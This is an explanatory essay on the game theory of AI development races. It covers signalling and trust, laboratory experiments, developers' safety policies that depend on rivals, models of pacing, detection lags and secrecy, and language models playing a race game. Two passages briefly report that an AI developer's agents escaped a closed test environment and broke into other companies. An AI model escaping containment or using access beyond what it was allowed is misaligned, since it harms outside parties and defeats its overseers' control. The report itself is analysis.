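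Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in this model in which talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, as long as players who always arm are very rare. The most peaceful and the most aggressive players both call themselves doves, while those in between, who mainly want to know what the other side will do, call themselves hawks. When two self-declared hawks meet, neither arms, because each has shown that it is not one of the most aggressive. Two self-declared doves mostly don't arm either, because the nervous players whose fear would have spread have called themselves hawks.

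The messages carry information only because some players choose the unflattering one. If every developer calls its own model safe, the claims don't distinguish one type of developer from another, and the spiral continues. The equilibrium also fails if determined racers are common, because they send the dovish message too. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British fleet while intending to ignore his treaties.

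Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, proposed reassuring rivals through signals that are risky to send. Suppose the developers in the worked example meet twice, that bad ones always race, and that anyone who races in the first round faces a race in the second. Restraint in the first round is then worthwhile even if a developer puts the chance that its rival is normal as low as 25 percent, compared with 67 percent if there were only one round. The developer risks losing 2 to find out whether it can have 5 later. But a more cunning rival might restrain in the first round and race in the second. Kydd's central result is that reassurance works if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation, and a developer can issue a press release without any such willingness.

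Kydd thought that such spirals between parties that both mean well probably account for a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree. In their repeated version of the game, two normal players eventually learn to trust each other if both can see when one has misread the other. If misreadings are private, a player cannot tell whether its rival is aggressive or is reacting to a misreading, and lasting conflict can remain quite likely even when misreadings are extremely rare. A developer rarely knows how its rivals interpreted its last announcement, so the case with private misreadings seems closer to its position.

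### Words and past conduct in the laboratory

People mostly don't reason like game theorists, though these models assume they do. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) reports thirteen sessions with twenty people each, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each person played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, ten of a stag hunt and ten of Chicken, a game in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Opponents changed every round. In some sessions, players knew nothing about their opponents. In others, one member of each pair sent a message about their intended move. In the rest, one member saw what the other had done against somebody else in the previous round.

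| | No information | Message | Past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Cooperation, stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Both chose alike, stag hunt | 51% | 84% | 67% |
| Cooperation, Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% |

In the stag hunt, messages were a better guide to what players would do than their past conduct. Messages turned out to be true 89 percent of the time, while players repeated their previous action 80 percent of the time. Past conduct was the better guide in the prisoner's dilemma, where players repeated their previous action 72 percent of the time and 63 percent of messages were true. Only about half of the players who promised to cooperate in that game did so. With only three sessions for each version of the stag hunt, the differences in cooperation rates between versions were not statistically significant, but messages did significantly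 raise players' earnings and the chance that both players chose the same action.

This evidence that talk helps may not apply to AI development, even if AI development is an assurance game, because Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt gives a defector 55 whatever the other player does, so a liar gains nothing. In Aumann's game and in the worked example, a liar does gain. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared the two kinds of stag hunt. When both players had announced that they would cooperate, they did so 96 percent of the time in the game where a liar gained nothing, and 50 percent of the time in the game where a liar gained.

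Charness got a much more encouraging result from 252 people in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent the other a written message stating an intended move, and then both chose. Although the payoffs rewarded a successful lie, the pairs reached mutual cooperation 86 percent of the time, compared with between 13 and 21 percent when nobody could send a message. Honesty alone does not explain this, because in a prisoner's dilemma under the same rules, 79 percent of the messages promised cooperation, but only 12 percent of the players who promised it kept their word.

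Charness then changed the order, so that the sender had to choose a move before writing the message. Most of the benefit disappeared, and the results were not dramatically different from those without messages. AI developers make both kinds of statement. "We will slow down if you do" is about a choice still to come, while "Our model is safe" is about finished work, and a developer that skimped on that work can no longer make the statement true by deciding to honour it. Going by this experiment, rivals should give more credit to promises of restraint than to claims of safety. However, the senders were anonymous students with a few pesetas at stake, and their choices came to light within minutes. Their situation was very different from that of a company with a trillion-dollar market in view.

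In situations that involve trust, evidence of past conduct has raised cooperation more than messages have. Bracht and Feltovich used a game in which an investor hands money to an allocator, who can share the proceeds or keep them. Letting the investor see the allocator's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, while messages had little effect. *Words, Deeds and Lies*, by Duffy and Feltovich, reports an experiment that gave players several signals at once. The signals helped when they all pointed to the same action but made things worse when they conflicted. A developer that talks about caution while releasing models as fast as it can may therefore reassure its rivals less than one that says nothing.

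### Safety policies that depend on rivals

If distrust does push developers to race, their safety policies should show some sign of it, and OpenAI's does. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added a clause about competitors to OpenAI's policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to assess that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In a later governance document, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

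This clause can sensibly be read as the conditional commitment of a player in an assurance game, who wants to show restraint if the others do. But a developer will struggle to judge whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" when most of what it knows about them comes from the rival's own description.

Two companies with such clauses might each keep their safeguards 10 points above where they believe the other's are, on a 100-point scale. If both start at 80 and each underrates the other by 20 points, the first believes the second is at 60 and relaxes to 70. The second then believes the first is at 50 and relaxes to 60. Both keep falling, each sincerely believing that it is the more careful. If each underrated the other by less than 10 points, the same rule would lead both to tighten their safeguards. A promised margin therefore gives no protection when a company underrates its rival by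 more than that margin. Nothing suggests that such a slide has happened, and OpenAI's conditions would slow one down.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem: the risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down.

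Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's doubt that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

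The old pledge was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives its author's personal views on the change, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still addresses the subject, in an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

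Anthropic's argument works like the example with two harms. It assumes that Anthropic's systems would be safer than those of any company that overtook it, and concludes that slowing down would make things worse. Its rivals can make the same argument about Anthropic, and none of these companies can settle the matter by pointing to its own published assurances. Still, these documents are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic's complaint that competitors are moving ahead is partly about speed, and better evidence of the competitors' safety would not address that part. A company that wanted to loosen its rules to increase revenue would also find it convenient to blame competition.

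### Money and prestige

The most obvious objection is that AI companies would race even if they believed everything their rivals said, because the winner stands to become very rich and famous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and links roughly 40 percent of the American stock market to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes how the temptation arises without any distrust. As AI gets cheaper to run and its work gets harder for people to check, a company can profit by deploying unverified systems, because it keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on society.

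*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) isolates this motive in a model where two developers compete for a prize. Skipping safety precautions makes a developer faster but risks a disaster that wipes out only its own winnings, so neither developer fears the other's system. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, then for any risk of disaster between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would be better off if both took precautions, yet the population drifts towards skipping them.

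Han and colleagues then let developers in their model pledge to be safe. Some partners deal only with developers who have pledged, so one strategy is to make the pledge to attract them and then ignore it. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary pledges need sanctions to be effective, either from the other developer or from an outside institution.

Baliga and Sjöström treat greed and fear as separate quantities, and the example with two harms can be split the same way. If its rival races, a developer that puts the harm from its own system at 2 and from its rival's at 10 gains 5 by racing instead of restraining itself. It gains 3 from a better chance at the prize (greed) and 3 from a lower chance that the rival's dangerous system wins (fear), and it loses 1 from the harm its own system might do. Greed and fear therefore count equally in this case. If the rival restrains itself, fear adds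 nothing, and the developer races only for the prize.

A larger prize strengthens the objection. If winning were worth 20 instead of 10, a developer would race past a restrained rival whenever it estimated its own harm at less than 7.5, twice the old limit. A developer that estimated the harm at 5 would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

But developers can change their minds about how dangerous their own systems are, and may slow down even when the prize is just as large. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. It had as much money at stake as before. Doubts about rivals' safety work can push a company that is worried about its own systems back into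 the race, but a company that is sure of its systems would at most use those doubts as an excuse.

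## Can restraint last if each side can watch the other?

Developers can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. A developer that speeds up while a rival holds back therefore gains less if the rival soon notices and speeds up too. This can make restraint stable even between companies that would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if each notices quickly enough when the other speeds up.

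In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh asked when two companies that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government making them.

### The model

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

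There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm is above it, both face a *hazard*, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard may grow with the leader's distance above the threshold. During a pause, the hazard remains until safety has caught up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), so its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. Firms discount future profits at rate r. *Pacing* means moving along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

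Fudenberg and Koh compare patterns of risk using the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual race. The conclusion of their main theorem depends on this value.

| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
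| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower boundary is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to g. If the hazard is smaller than that, the firms do not want a joint slowdown because they would lose more than they gain. The upper boundary is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing alone, which is higher because the firm also loses ground to its rival. If the hazard exceeds the upper boundary, a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never does.

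### The threat of a renewed race

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is one half. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard, 0.9, lies between them. The first case assumes that the firms start level at the threshold, the hazard above it is constant, and each firm must keep the speed it chooses at the start. The model's formulas then give these payoffs, as multiples of a firm's initial rate of profit.

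| Own payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Race** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and with a constant hazard the same is true everywhere between the two boundaries.

If each firm can see the other's speed at once and respond, a firm that speeds up can no longer get 0.417, because that payoff depends on its rival pacing forever. The rival races too, and the firm gets 0.345, which is less than the 0.400 it would get by continuing to pace. The firms are now in an assurance game, even though the technology, profits and danger are unchanged.

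Restraint can last if both firms follow what game theorists call a *grim trigger* strategy. Both pace as long as neither has ever raced, and if either does, both race forever. The threat works only if a firm would carry it out, and here it would, because holding back against a racing rival leaves it worse off. If a firm holds back enough to end up 0.1 units of capability behind where full speed would have taken it, its profits are 18 percent lower, while its chance of survival is at most 20 percent higher, which does not quite make up for the loss.

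Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a wide range of profit functions, permanent pacing can be an equilibrium exactly when both firms prefer it to a permanent race, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary. So if firms can see each other perfectly, restraint need not fail just because each is tempted to cheat.

Restraint can still fail because racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader at the threshold that has a lead of 0.1 over its rival. If the leader slows to the safe pace, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume the race without its lead and earns 0.3396 in total, less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. So the leader will not slow down for a rival it expects to race regardless.

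If the rival catches up and then joins the leader at the safe pace, the same slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to join. This trust threshold is much lower than the two-thirds in the first worked example because the leader can see what its rival does and loses little by trying.

Firms that can watch each other do not always settle on the safest arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can earn more by taking turns to race than by pacing if profits grow fast enough during a race to outweigh both discounting and the hazard. The threat of a permanent race then keeps each firm to its turn, but taking turns still exposes everyone to a risk of disaster.

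### How long cheating can stay hidden

Developers can see their rivals' products, but not the models their rivals are still building or using internally. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed *detection lag*, L. A firm deploys a new capability L units of time after developing it. Until then, rivals can't see it, and it brings no profit or risk. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore gains on its rival for L units of time before the rival can respond. The rival can then match its speed, but the firm keeps the lead it gained.

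With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula makes secret racing worth 0.4167 − 0.0718 exp(−2.4L).

| Detection lag L | Value of secret racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |
| No detection | 0.417 | 0.400 |

Pacing can last only if the detection lag is at most about 0.61. With a longer lag, the threat of a renewed race comes too late to deter cheating, and the firms return to a prisoner's dilemma. The lag matters only between the two boundaries. Below the lower one, firms would not pace even if they could see each other's actions immediately. At or above the upper one, pacing can last with any lag, because overtaking a careful rival is too dangerous to be worthwhile, even in secret.

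A lag of 0.61 is measured in units of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability, so its length in months depends on how fast AI progresses. Gaining one unit of capability multiplies a firm's profits by about seven if its rival stands still. If that took a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean a firm valued a dollar of profit a year away at only 5 cents. If it took thirty years, the discount rate would be an ordinary 10 percent a year and the longest tolerable lag would be 18 years, but AI would be progressing implausibly slowly.

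A firm that races secretly for 0.61 units of time gains about 0.30 units of capability on its rival, which permanently raises its profits 36 percent above what it would earn in a level race. In this example, pacing fails if a firm can build a larger lead than that before anyone notices.

The model simplifies the effects of hidden AI systems. A developer that used an internal system to help build the next one could gain ground faster than the formula allows, which would shorten the tolerable lag. But internal systems can also be dangerous before their release, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from a test environment. A developer racing in secret would then face some of the risk before earning any of the extra profit, which would make cheating less attractive.

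Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with ongoing access like an employee's. An evaluator that reported only whether released products were safe would not shorten the lag.

### When detection has a deadline

In practice an inspector may find cheating quickly, slowly or not at all. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. Discovering a violation helps only if it happens before the cheating country has gained a decisive advantage. If both countries pause, each gets a payoff of 2.5. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. If the rival finds out in time and resumes development, both get 1.0.

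In this example, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to remove a country's incentive to break out, because it would gain 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it were caught in time. But at that detection rate, a country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

The time available to respond also shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later can progress faster. In Gan's illustration, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started a secret programme when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. Inspections would then have to produce findings at about twice the original rate. At the cost Gan assumes, inspections stop being worthwhile for the two countries after about 19 months. If the countries had equal computing power, the one behind would need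 only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and they could not reach an agreement unless monitoring cost less.

These dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after resuming. If only that final level mattered, cheating would not give the follower a decisive advantage.

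Gan also shows how the threat of a renewed race can lose its credibility. In the example, a country that catches its rival prefers racing (a payoff of 1.0) to waiting (0.6). In a harsher version, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than respond, and the other country knows it. Monitoring then cannot deter a breakout until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a very high hazard supports restraint because it also deters the firm that would break out. Gan's cheating country is still tempted because it hopes to win sole control.

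Restraint may also be hard to reverse. A company that disbanded its research teams could not easily threaten to restart. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. A firm that stops first can only hope that its rival will follow after finding out. If the delay is too long, on average more than 15 units of time in the paper's example, the firms can race forever, each continuing because the other does.

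A partial improvement in monitoring could leave these firms worse off. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If a firm takes longer than about 2.3 units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped, both can agree to stop at the same moment, since waiting for proof would take too long. With a shorter delay, each prefers to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first and letting the rival see it becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56.

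### False alarms

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms never mistake a careful rival for a cheat. Suppose instead that, in the example with a hazard of 0.9, a false alarm occurs on average once every two units of time. Both firms see it and then race permanently, as the grim trigger prescribes. Pacing is then worth 0.391 to each firm instead of 0.400. The firms still prefer it to an immediate race, but cheating is now relatively more attractive, so the longest tolerable lag falls from 0.61 to 0.51.

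False alarms harm everyone outside the firms more than those figures suggest. A false alarm will eventually start a race that never ends, and because the race carries a constant risk of disaster, disaster is certain to happen at some point. The firms accept this arrangement because they care little about distant profits.

A more forgiving response would be a short race followed by a return to pacing. But racing takes the firms above the safety threshold, and they must then pause until safety catches up. With these numbers, a race lasting 0.1 units of time requires a pause of the same length, and the two together carry a 16 percent chance of disaster. If the race lasts longer than about 0.12 units, the firms would rather keep racing forever than pause. For the same reason, firms whose systems are already far ahead of safety may be unable to start pacing, however well they can watch each other.

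It would be safer to check an alarm before responding to it, but checking would delay the response. Theory gives some support to punishments that allow for mistakes. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models a large population playing prisoner's dilemmas with unreliable information about one another. Within the class of equilibria considered, the best strategies tolerate some apparent defections. Everyone still does worse as errors become more common, and the losses grow faster than they would between two fixed partners.

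### A third firm

More firms mean more chances for a false alarm. If false alarms in the example were three times as frequent, as they might be with six firms instead of two, the longest tolerable lag would fall to 0.39, even if nothing else changed.

Having many firms in the race need not prevent restraint if they can all see what the others are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a limit on the race extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops. Each firm that stops knows the rest will see it, and the last firm left has no reason to continue alone.

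A third firm that nobody can watch, or that would race regardless, is a more serious problem. The hazard depends on the leading firm, so once the third firm crosses the safety threshold, pacing by the two careful firms no longer keeps anyone safe, and they lose profits as it pulls ahead. A third firm well below the threshold does no immediate harm, so the others could pace until it got close, but they would need to know how close it was.

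Some models also suggest that firms race harder in crowded markets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A companion paper of Gan's, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models three competing laboratories. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, it finds that a rule common to all three would cut this to 5.8 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, the rule would cut it to 3.8 percent. These figures show how much the laboratories might gain from a common rule, but not whether they would keep to it.

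### Where the danger begins and whom it hurts

Firms can keep pace with the safety threshold only if they know where it is, and in practice nobody can measure the state of safety research directly. If one firm believed the threshold was further along than its rival did, it might move up to it in good faith, and its rival would think it was cheating. The two firms could still disagree about this even if each knew exactly how fast the other was moving.

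Research on climate treaties suggests that such uncertainty could be very damaging. Barrett (2012) found in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* that countries can easily coordinate to stay below a known threshold for catastrophe if the benefit of avoiding it far exceeds the cost. Coordination typically collapses when they are unsure where the threshold lies. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect.

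*Racing to Ruin* assumes that disaster strikes when firms cross an unknown threshold. The firms still stop if they can see each other immediately and each knows that the other is rational. They share an estimate of the risk at each level of capability. Rival developers might therefore be able to hold back without knowing exactly where the threshold is, as long as they agreed on the odds of disaster and on what counts as going too far.

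The threat of a renewed race also depends on how much the firms themselves would lose in a disaster. If each disaster permanently halved both firms' profits instead of ending them, the firms in the example would behave as if the hazard were 0.45 instead of 0.9. This is below the lower boundary of 0.5, so both would prefer to race, and watching each other would not slow them down.

In both *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and Han and colleagues' model, a reckless firm harms only itself. A careful firm therefore has less to fear from a renewed race, because it can stay careful and hope its rival fails.

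Companies that build similar systems are more likely to share a disaster, but the similarity may also lead them to deploy sooner. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are closely correlated. They also found that firms have a reason to wait, because they can learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. A company might then hold back because it wants its rival to go first, and it would have no reason to threaten a race if its rival did.

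## Can learning a rival's position make the race more dangerous?

Learning a rival's position can make the race more dangerous if the rivals turn out to be close. A developer that reveals its internal progress shortens the detection lag, but it also shows its rivals how far ahead or behind they are. Two developers that discover they are level may both cut corners on safety to get ahead, when each would have been more careful without knowing.

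The best-known version of this warning is a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which a journal published in 2016.

### Three states of knowledge

Each team in the model has a *capability*, equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a *safety level* s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, in which case every team gets 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is that team's *enmity* towards the winner. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

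Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent, but its AI would work only nine times in ten, so its chance of winning with a working AI would fall to 49 percent. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

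If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A strong team can be careful because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team has little hope of winning unless it takes risks. The average risk of disaster in this case is 33 percent.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower can overtake it with any safety level below 0.2, and will, because it gets nothing from losing. To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, so that the follower could only draw level by dropping every precaution. The leader then wins with an AI that has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The average risk is 42 percent.

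| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 80% | 70% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Most of the damage comes from pairs like the first, in which both teams are strong and would have been careful if they had not known each other's positions. Openness helps when one team is far ahead, and can help a little when both are weak.

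Even in this model, making capabilities public is not always more dangerous than keeping them private. When capability counts for little (µ = 0.5) and losing is more bearable (e = 0.5), the risk is 67 percent with public capabilities and 78 percent with private ones. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is about 67 percent either way, because having so many teams already creates most of the danger that openness could add.

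### When luck decides part of the race

In this model, the slightest lead in score guarantees victory, which is why a close rival is so frightening. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to the outcome, so that a team whose score is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A team with a lead of 0.5 wins 88 percent of the time if m is 4 and 73 percent of the time if m is 2. The original model is the case in which m is infinite.

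A small example with their rule shows how luck matters. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to have a capability of 0 or 1, and e is 1. If the teams know their capabilities are equal, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less.

| Decisiveness m | Risk if known to be level | Risk if known to be 1 apart | Average risk, public | Average risk, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
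| 4 | 50% | 15% | 32% | 21% |
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

When m is 4, two strong teams that cannot see each other choose a safety level of 0.95. If they learn that they are equally strong, they lower it to 0.5. When m is 2, cutting corners gains so little that teams that know they are evenly matched take full precautions. Secrecy is slightly worse in this case, because a weak team that cannot see its rival lowers its safety level to 0.86 in case the rival is strong, even if the rival is also weak.

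Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same kind of reversal when capability can take any value up to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Openness is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and less dangerous below that. The threshold of 6 is probably too high, because their formula for private knowledge counts luck as part of a team's capability and so makes strong teams more reckless than they should be. For example, with m at 4 and complete enmity, the formula gives the strongest possible team a safety level of 0.86, though that team would do better with 1 if its rival followed the formula. If strong teams are more careful than the formula implies, private knowledge is safer than it appears, and openness is better only in races where luck matters more.

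The danger of openness therefore depends on how much luck remains in AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when they are refining an existing technology. They also expect it to rise as a race nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government was spending heavily on the project. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would be safest early in the race and most dangerous near the end, when developers would most want to know where their rivals stood.

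Secrecy has its own dangers, because a developer can overestimate its rival. Einstein said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed them. By 1961 the United States had discovered the exaggeration, but it had built 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up. They contrast it with the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were a close second and made them compete harder. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since prestige and domestic politics could explain much of the same behaviour.

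A wide gap may not reduce the risk in a race between bitter enemies. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a state that is behind waits to use a dangerous technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that paper, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

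The losing team may also cause a disaster, for example by testing its own unsafe system. If overall safety depends on both teams, each benefits less from its own precautions, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both teams then cut their precautions further. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the teams know about each other.

### How people behave when they can see the gap

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points that round than a safe one, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20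 percent chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

Unsafe choices also increased the winner's risk of losing everything it had earned. For a player who was unsafe in every round, this risk reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent treatment and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two. Contrary to the experimenters' predictions, players were no safer in the 90 percent treatment than in the 60 percent one, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

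The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the other player's last move. If a player had just made a safe choice and the race was about level, an unsafe move by the other player multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8.

Falling behind had a smaller and less certain effect. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34 percent. This would take a player who was otherwise unsafe half the time to 57 percent. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The experimenters had not planned this analysis in advance. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated relationship was reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe.

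Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A reanalysis in *Humans Are More Diverse* found that winners chose the unsafe option 16 percentage points more often than losers. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people take risks to catch up, but less than its title suggests.

The experiment also cannot show whether seeing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous, because every player could always see both positions. Testing this would require a second group to play the same game without seeing the gap. Unsafe players could also ruin only themselves, so nobody had to fear a rival's recklessness, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

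### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the game with seven language models in place of people, each playing against copies of itself.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

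The seventh, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The average for people was near the middle, but individual people varied far more than separate runs of the same model. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games covered all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

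The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano, without that description, chose the unsafe option about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

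Some of this may reflect confusion rather than strategy. The researchers tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail on its understanding of the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the table, so we don't know how well those models understood the game. A description of an executive's taste for risk also shifted some models' unsafe play by as much as 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured taste for risk made almost no difference. The results are therefore poor evidence about how people, let alone companies, would behave.

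Games like these can show that a pattern is possible and that it does not require greed or an unusual appetite for risk. The human players matched each other's unsafe moves with only £2 at stake. But the size of the effect in a twenty-minute game between strangers is a poor guide to how a company would behave, because a company has investors, regulators and a reputation, and makes decisions over months. Larger stakes could make a company more careful to avoid disaster or more desperate to win. Companies can also do things the players could not, such as talk to each other, merge or sign an agreement.

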